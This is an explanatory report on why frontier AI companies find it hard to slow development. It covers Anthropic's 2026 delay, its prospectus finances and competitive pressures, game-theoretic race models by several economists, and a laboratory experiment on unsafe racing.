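# Why AI companies find it hard to hold back, and whether regulation comes too late

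## What is the race between AI companies, and what would restraint mean?

A handful of companies compete with one another to train the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for slower development so that safety work could catch up. Some added that a company that slowed down alone would lose out to less careful rivals. Others think rules would come too late anyway, because the technology has already spread.

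Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, lists four companies as the biggest: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT and ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Meta belongs on the list too. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored 154.6 on the index, while the Grok model from the same month scored 148.9.

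The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download their trained parameters (the weights), so the developers cannot recall them.

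Anthropic's finances are the best documented because it had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It was the first company devoted to frontier AI to sell shares this way, so much of what outsiders know about the commercial side of the race comes from Anthropic's own account.

### From training run to product

A company could hold back at any stage of a model's development. The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns from a very large dataset and acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2024 interview that pretraining alone can take months and occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Starting pretraining late delays every later stage. Anthropic held back at this stage in November 2026,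 when it postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model to January, a delay of at least six weeks according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The company next fine-tunes the model by having people score its answers and using the scores to train it towards the answers they prefer. It then tests the model for safety problems, often with help from outside groups. The company can hold back at this stage by testing for longer, or by refusing to go on until the model meets a standard the company set beforehand.

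A company can then use a finished model internally before any customer has it. Much of this use now goes toward building the next model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to automate this research fully, and as a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not. Internal use therefore matters commercially even though nobody pays for it. Anthropic has promised a modest limit, which is to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make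 later models more capable.

Release is the last stage, and it comes in degrees. A developer can start with a few chosen users, sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners were already using the model to find and fix bugs ahead of its public release.

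### What counts as restraint

*Restraint* is a developer's choice to delay training, delay or limit release, or devote resources to safety even though this slows development, when no law requires it. Those resources can include staff and computing power. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and UA.News reports that it is transferring more than 100 others. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used by AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Those shares come from a company blog post and cover only one week, so they show the rough scale but not a trend.

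Keeping weights private is an unusual form of restraint because a company that sells access to its models already has good commercial reasons to do it, and so gives up little. Protecting the weights well against theft does require some sacrifice, and Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of machines for that purpose.

The forms of restraint also differ in how much outsiders can check. People notice when a company announces a model and then withholds it. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date. The public therefore has only the company's word for the length of the delay. It is just as hard to verify how much a company loses by holding back. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

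A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise about safety that its maker can change or drop without legal penalty, such as the 14-day rule. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor who has employee-like access at a developer and checks whether the developer keeps its safety commitments.

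### Customers, bills and shareholders

The most direct pressure comes from customers. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have not signed long-term contracts, according to The Indian Express, citing a Reuters review of a draft prospectus, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That figure somewhat overstates the danger of a delay, because it includes customers who moved to the newest Claude but might have kept paying for the old one.

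Better evidence of switching comes from Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to many different models. Open models processed 13% of the text that Vercel handled in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers moved much of their routine text to cheaper models and kept paying Anthropic for the rest. Prices are also falling quickly, so a company that doesn't improve its models has to keep charging less for them. The research firm Morningstar estimates that processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance costs 50 cents, down from $17 at the end of 2024.

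AI companies' revenue has grown so fast that investors now expect it to keep growing. Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But growth had been 145% in the second quarter, and TechCentral.ie links the slowdown to a fall in the valuation that investors discussed, from $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI told prospective investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to an unnamed source in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

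Spending commitments for data centres also make it harder to hold back. Anthropic had committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases by the time of its amended prospectus in November 2026. Nearly all of it was for computing, and $69.8 billion was due within 12 months. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of sales. An earlier draft of the prospectus gave a lower total, about 80% of which Anthropic would have to pay even if it left the machines idle. To cover these bills, Anthropic needs sales far above today's, and the payments would still fall due if it delayed a model. A delay may lose the company less than these figures suggest, though, because it expects a shortage of computing power, more than a shortage of demand, to limit its growth. Chips that are not training a new model could therefore serve paying customers in the meantime.

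Investors put pressure on AI companies more through money than through votes. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest listing on record, or $107.3 billion including a private sale of shares. Its seven founders keep 50.1% of the vote, so the public shareholders cannot order them to speed up. Shareholders can, however, sell their shares or decline to invest more when the company next needs money. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outrun safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would not list in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A month later, OpenAI was still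 seeking money from private investors.

Companies compete for staff too. Karpf, a critic of the industry, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that top engineers at its competitors get pay packages of eight or nine figures. Safety teams need many of the same people, so moving them to safety work slows development. Employees who own shares gain when the company grows, but staff can also press for caution. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives.

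### Seven weeks at the top

Competition between AI companies is close. In July 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each leading model had stayed at the top of its index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from then until June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

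The count tracks models rather than companies, so it includes cases where a company overtakes itself. OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days until OpenAI released GPT-5, which led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change at the top. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 against 150.0 for GPT-5, a difference well inside the margin of error. Seven weeks is therefore too short an estimate of how long one company stays ahead of the others.

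Even so, the figure helps explain why Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial". He says that each American developer is usually only a few months ahead of the next, and that the American lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week pause would use up a good part of such a lead, and a one-year pause would use up all of it.

### Where "arms race" misleads

People often call this contest an arms race, which is partly right because each company watches its position relative to the others and feels pressure to respond when one advances. The term fits competition between countries best. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the White House, goes further, arguing that any slowing lets adversaries catch up.

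The arms race comparison is much weaker for companies than for states. AI companies sell computing power to their rivals, while states in an arms race do not usually help each other make weapons. Anthropic has agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and resell its models. The race is also not winner-take-all, since several developers earn billions at the same time.

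Customers can also choose which AI companies to trust, so a reputation for safety can make up for some of the commercial disadvantage of caution. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and safety has been part of Anthropic's public identity ever since. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the announcement, but the delay clearly did not scare investors away.

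In Karpf's view, the companies are racing for market share and investors' money, and regulation can change what a market rewards. Amodei himself has warned of a commercial *race to the bottom*, in which companies repeatedly cut their safety efforts to keep up with rivals who have cut theirs. This is a *collective-action problem*, in which all would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back.

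### Two separate claims

The claim is that competition keeps a frontier developer from slowing down even when its leaders fear the results. If it held back alone, it would lose customers, capital and staff to its rivals, and they would build the dangerous systems anyway.

The "out of the barn" claim is that rules are pointless because AI capabilities have already spread too far to control. The name comes from the saying about shutting the barn door once the horse has gone. The spread of a capability from the few who first had it to many others is called *diffusion*. As evidence of it, people who make the claim can cite open-weight models, which Epoch AI has found to be an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

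Either claim could be true without the other. Competition might make every voluntary pause fail, while a law that bound all developers could still work. That is roughly Amodei's position when he asks Congress to legislate. Or a rich company with loyal customers might be free to hold a model back, but a rival might already have released an equally capable one for anyone to download.

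## Why might a company that fears the danger still refuse to slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes the exchange and asks why firms that would all rather slow down find it so hard.

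Researchers usually study this question with game theory. A game lists the players, the choices open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of choices. A researcher can represent the danger as a number, raise or lower it, and see how high it must be before a self-interested firm would hold back.

### Two firms, two choices

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) sets out one of the simplest models of the race. Two firms compete to build a powerful AI system, and each either follows safety procedures or skips them. Following them costs c and slows the work, so a safe firm moves at speed 1 and an unsafe firm at a higher speed, s. The firms share a benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds, so two equally fast firms get b/2 each. If only one skips safety, it gets s/(s+1) of the benefit and its rival gets 1/(s+1).

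Suppose that the benefit is 12, that an unsafe firm is twice as fast, and that safety costs 1. A firm then gets the following amounts, before any allowance for disaster:

| The firm's own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c = 5 | b/(s+1) − c = 3 |
| Unsafe | sb/(s+1) = 8 | b/2 = 6 |

Skipping safety raises a firm's payoff by 3 whatever the rival does. But an unsafe firm may also cause a disaster, and Han and colleagues treat this risk as personal, meaning it falls on the firm that skipped safety. If the probability of disaster is p, the firm keeps its gains with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoffs are those in the bottom row multiplied by (1 − p). This one-round version simplifies the original, in which the race runs for many rounds and the results depend on how far away the finish is.

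| Risk to an unsafe firm (p) | Unsafe against a safe rival (safe pays 5) | Unsafe against an unsafe rival (safe pays 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.2 | 5.4 | Both skip safety, and both prefer it that way |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 4.5 | Both skip safety, though both would gain if neither did |
| 0.40 | 4.8 | 3.6 | Each does best by copying the other |
| 0.60 | 3.2 | 2.4 | Both are safe |

At a risk of 0.25, the firms are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by skipping safety, whatever the other does, so both skip it and expect 4.5, when each would have had 5 if both had been safe. Both firms in this example know they face a one-in-four chance of ruin, and they accept it because they would otherwise fall behind.

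At a risk of 0.4, there are two stable outcomes, or *Nash equilibria*, in which neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. Either both firms are safe or both skip safety. If its rival is safe, a firm gets 5 by being safe and 4.8 by skipping safety, but if its rival is unsafe, it gets 3 by being safe and 3.6 by skipping safety. Two firms that start out careful can therefore stay careful without any law or contract, while two that start out careless stay careless because each would lose by switching to safety alone. Once the risk passes 0.5, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does.

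In this game, a company will slow down if it is afraid enough. A company that put its own risk of ruin at 60% would slow down whatever its rivals did. This result depends heavily on the risk being specific to that company.

### When the disaster hits everyone

The disasters that AI executives warn about would harm more than the company that caused them. Suppose instead that a disaster ruins both firms, and that its probability, p, is the same whether one firm skips safety or both do. A safe firm facing an unsafe rival now gets its payoff of 3 only if no disaster occurs, which has probability 1 − p. If it joined the race, it would get 6 with the same probability. At a risk of 0.6, it expects 1.2 by staying safe and 2.4 by joining. At a risk of 0.9, the figures are 0.3 and 0.6. Joining doubles the expected payoff at any risk below 1, because 1 − p multiplies both payoffs.

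*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In its model, no catastrophe is large enough to deter the racers, contrary to what many people expect. The paper calls this outcome a "fatalistic equilibrium".

In the two-firm example, though, a good outcome is still possible. When the risk is above 0.375, a firm prefers to be safe if its rival is safe, and both then get a payoff of 5. They race only if each expects the other to race.

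The cancellation also depends on the assumption that a second unsafe firm adds no danger. If each unsafe firm brought its own independent risk, the payoff would be 6(1 − p)² for joining the race and 3(1 − p) for staying out, and a firm would again hold back once the risk passed 0.5. An executive who says that rivals will build the dangerous system anyway is therefore also claiming that one more firm in the race hardly changes the odds of disaster.

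### How a lead pays for safety

Firms can also choose how safe to make their AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work on AI races cites. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

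A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster therefore hurts them all equally. *Enmity*, written e, measures how much a team minds losing to another. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, so at enmity 0 the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

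Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader picks a safety level S, and the runner-up has two options.

- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below S − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of almost S − Δ, so that is what winning is worth.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability S and is then worth 1 − e to the runner-up, so this option is worth S(1 − e).

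The runner-up cuts its safety if S − Δ is more than S(1 − e), which simplifies to S > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If Δ/e is above 1, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. At that enmity, a lead of 0.4 would be enough for complete safety.

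The example also shows why a leader might think restraint is irresponsible. If the leader in the 80% case raised its safety from 0.2 to 0.3, the runner-up would overtake it with safety just under 0.1, and the risk of disaster would rise to about 90%. In this model, a careful leader does more good by staying ahead than by slowing down, unless its lead is large or the runner-up slows down too.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

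| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When the teams know how far along everyone is, the danger rises because the runner-up in a crowded field tends to be close behind. More knowledge also tends to raise the risk, which surprised the researchers. A leader that can see a close rival knows it has to cut corners on safety, while a team that knows nothing chooses one moderate level of safety and sticks to it.

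Both findings have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

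### More firms, and a firm that commits itself

In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding one unit of safety always takes away one unit of speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models each firm as splitting scarce resources, such as computing power, between reaching AGI first and making it safe. If more firms share the same total, a larger part goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in what the authors call doom.

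They also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained why in an article from her university, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The same fatalism appears in the two-firm example once the disaster is shared, and it is one explanation for why executives warn about a technology while spending billions to build it.

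The number of firms also determines whether a limit on computing power would reduce the risk of doom. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms, they put enough of the extra into safety to lower the risk. Above the critical number of firms, more resources raise it. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. She and her co-authors also see a case for a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care.

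Their most hopeful result is that if one firm can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, the rivals should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. But a voluntary commitment may not convince them. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that a company that lobbies for rules on the whole industry may be acting in its own interest, because common rules relieve it of the pressure to cut back on safety.

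### Watching a rival slow down

In the models of Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues, each firm chooses only once. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, watch one another, and can change course. This makes restraint easier, because a firm can slow down on condition that its rival does too.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. They assume that only further development is dangerous, not the use of what already exists. A firm whose rival has stopped weighs the growth in profits from moving ahead against the risk. If another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, it continues. It stops when the chance of disaster reaches 4%.

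If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond the point where a lone firm would stop under this calculation, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will notice and want to stop too. They may still go further than a monopolist would, since competition adds a reason to continue. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

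Trust between rivals also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival is reckless and will never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms almost always stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and speeding up detection can make matters worse before further increases in speed make them better. This is because a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself.

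Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms pause, resume and choose any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at its own steady speed, g. The firms face no danger while both stay at or below the threshold, but once the more advanced firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. In this model, "pacing" means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

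In one example, safety advances at half of full speed. A firm's profits rise at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own capability and fall at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's. The firms' choices then depend on two comparisons.

If both firms race instead of pacing, capability grows faster by 0.5. Each extra unit is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to each firm, so racing adds 0.5 to the growth rate of each firm's profits. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, and the model has no equilibrium in which two equally capable firms pace forever.

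If its rival will race anyway, a firm that paces gives up the full value of its own extra capability, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Universal racing is therefore an equilibrium as long as the effective rate of disaster is at most 1. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing is also an equilibrium. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but universal racing no longer is.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, whose numbers are illustrative and not estimated from data, the rate of disaster is 0.9. Two firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold would each get a value of 0.400 by pacing forever and 0.345 by racing. A firm with a small lead that slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then races again gets 0.340. Slowing down alone lowers its value by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to rule it out for a firm that maximises profit, even though two level firms would each get 16% more by slowing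 down together than by racing.

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, two firms can both prefer mutual safety and still have no way of reaching it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a game in which they can keep to a slower pace whenever both do better that way than by racing, because each can threaten to race as soon as the other speeds up. The difficulty is then that a firm needs to believe its rival will respond to restraint with restraint.

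In the model, firms lose only profit in a disaster, so they may race at levels of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable. Firms that also cared about harm to society would race in fewer cases. Faster safety research helps too. If safety advanced at 0.9 of full speed instead of half, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

All this depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing, but much of the most advanced work happens inside companies before any release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone could respond. At moderate levels of risk, firms keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. An embedded evaluator who reported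 on internal models could shorten it.

When a company holds back a finished model, its rivals go longer without knowing how far it has got, unless it discloses its progress.

Fudenberg and Koh thus favour openness about capabilities, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually raises the danger. The results differ because firms in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so a leader that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms respond to each other's moves, so they can use the information to punish a rival that speeds up. The second setup fits today's developers better, since they compete through a long series of AI models. It would fit less well near the end of a race that one firm could win permanently.

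### Impatience, harm to others and the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much three of these motives contribute to the hurry, which none of the models above does. He models three companies during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three.

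One company also wins a commercial prize worth half of everything at stake, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

Gan asks how much safer one more month would have to make the takeoff before a company accepted the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A requirement of 1% means that the extra month must cut this total by 0.01. His baseline requirement for a racing company has three parts:

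| Motive | Safety gain required per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Impatience (money now is worth more than money later) | 0.25% |
| Harm to others (the company counts only a third of the danger it adds) | 0.50% |
| The contest for the prize | 7.5% |
| Total | about 8.3% |

When a common rule binds all three companies, the benefit of waiting has to outweigh only their impatience, because the rule counts all of the danger and one of them wins the prize however fast they move. When they race, the benefit has to be 33 times as high. Racing companies therefore use 50% of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that best served their joint interests, they would use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% probability.

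These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until it produced that behaviour. The 7.5% is therefore what impatience and harm to others don't explain, and nobody has measured it in the market. It would also include any other motive for hurrying, such as prestige or fear of a foreign rival.

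The contest's share also depends on which motive is removed first. If Gan starts by removing the contest, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he starts by making each company count all the danger it adds, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The two motives multiply each other, because a much smaller prize is enough to tempt a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger. The two figures average 65%. If the probability of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and disregard for harm to others becomes the larger cause.

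In Gan's model, if only one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is just 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. For this reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

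He is less confident than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will respond to restraint. In his model, a small slowdown by one of three companies leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without winning. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In his baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals ignore a small slowdown and respond only to a large one.

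Gan finds that open publication could make AI companies slow down, contrary to the common view that it makes a race more dangerous. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no race to win. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would take into account all the danger it added. The companies would then slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

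### When restraint pays

According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), five conditions make an AI company more likely to cooperate with its rivals by holding back: it trusts them to do the same, it gains more when all hold back, it loses less when it holds back alone, it gains less by taking advantage of a rival's restraint, and it does worse when nobody holds back.

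The two-firm table shows how much these conditions can matter. At a personal risk of 0.4, each firm does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks its rival will be safe with probability q, safety is worth 5q + 3(1 − q) and skipping it is worth 4.8q + 3.6(1 − q). Safety is the better choice only if the firm thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to be safe.

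Changing any one of the four payoffs by 0.4 in favour of restraint lowers the confidence that the firm needs from 75% to 50%. The change could be a slightly better result when both firms are safe, a slightly smaller loss from being safe alone, or a slightly worse result from skipping safety, whether or not the rival skips it too. Modest changes can therefore have a large effect when firms are near the boundary, but much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust would make a firm hold back.

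Some of these conditions already hold in part. Google owns shares in Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic succeeds, which lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Customers who pay for reliability offset some of what a company loses by being careful when its rivals are not. Embedded evaluators could provide the necessary trust. But large fixed bills for computing power make it more expensive for a company to delay when its rivals don't.

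Even without rivals, a company has little reason to slow down unless the delay makes the technology safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, a stop ends the danger at once, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model that is too advanced for the available safeguards stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. Gan includes both kinds of danger. In his baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, so waiting is well worth it. If safety research taught the companies nothing, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to already dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not make them slower. A pause is therefore easier to justify if the company can say what it will do with the time.

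### The prize and the price of safety

Critics object that these models predict a race because they assume a prize for the winner and a fixed trade-off between speed and safety. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the standard picture and has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing is a mistake even for a purely selfish player.

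The objection about the prize is strongest against *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the race ends when one team wins. The actual market supports several developers at once, and customers can switch again when the next AI model comes out. If Gan makes the contest in his model half as sensitive to arriving early, racing companies use 8% of their computing power for research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If he makes it twice as sensitive, the probability rises to 81%. But firms can have reason to race even if nobody ever wins outright, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. There, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and firms still race when the risk is low or when each expects the other to race.

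The trade-off between safety and speed is harder to settle. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may" face a competitive disadvantage, for example by losing market share while they test a model for longer. *Against racing to AGI* accepts, as a central assumption of its argument, that haste increases the danger, but it remains uncertain how much speed a company must give up for a given gain in safety. Some safety work also makes a product better, since customers want a model that follows instructions and does not leak their data. Other work, such as months of testing before release, mostly delays the product.

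Safety work and speed can also increase together when firms are able to adjust. In Gan's model, when every company must raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies take computing power away from customers and increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit.

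Whether firms choose safety can depend on how much speed they gain by skipping it. In the two-firm example, an unsafe firm was twice as fast as a safe one, and a 25% risk of disaster led to a prisoner's dilemma. If skipping safety made a firm only 10% faster and nothing else changed, both firms would choose safety without any agreement. Against a safe rival, a firm would expect about 4.7 from skipping safety and 5 from being safe. Against an unsafe rival, it would expect 4.5 from skipping safety and about 4.7 from being safe.

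## Do people in a race really take more risks?

Game theory predicts what a company would do if it worked out every payoff correctly and cared about nothing else. Real people may be more reckless or more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) notes that participants in laboratory contests have often taken bigger risks when a gamble could put them ahead, when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the money. Those contests rarely let players accept growing danger in order to develop a technology faster, so the two researchers built one that did.

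### A race for £2

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices. Each player ran a company and faced one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

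The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Companies also earned a few points each round, and an unsafe move always earned more than a safe one. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of its moves that had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

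Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But in both groups, 56% of moves were unsafe. A winner in the 90% group who made unsafe moves at that rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

The rules of the game help to explain why the danger mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length under these rules, and the rival is always safe. A player who is also always safe expects 59 points. The last two columns show what a player would expect from unsafe moves instead:

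| Maximum risk | Share of moves that were unsafe | Expected points from one unsafe move | Expected points from nine unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 56% | 99 | 12 |

One unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and it adds little risk even in the highest-risk group. So the maximum risk hardly matters to someone who only wants to get half a step ahead, though it matters a great deal to someone who is unsafe all the time.

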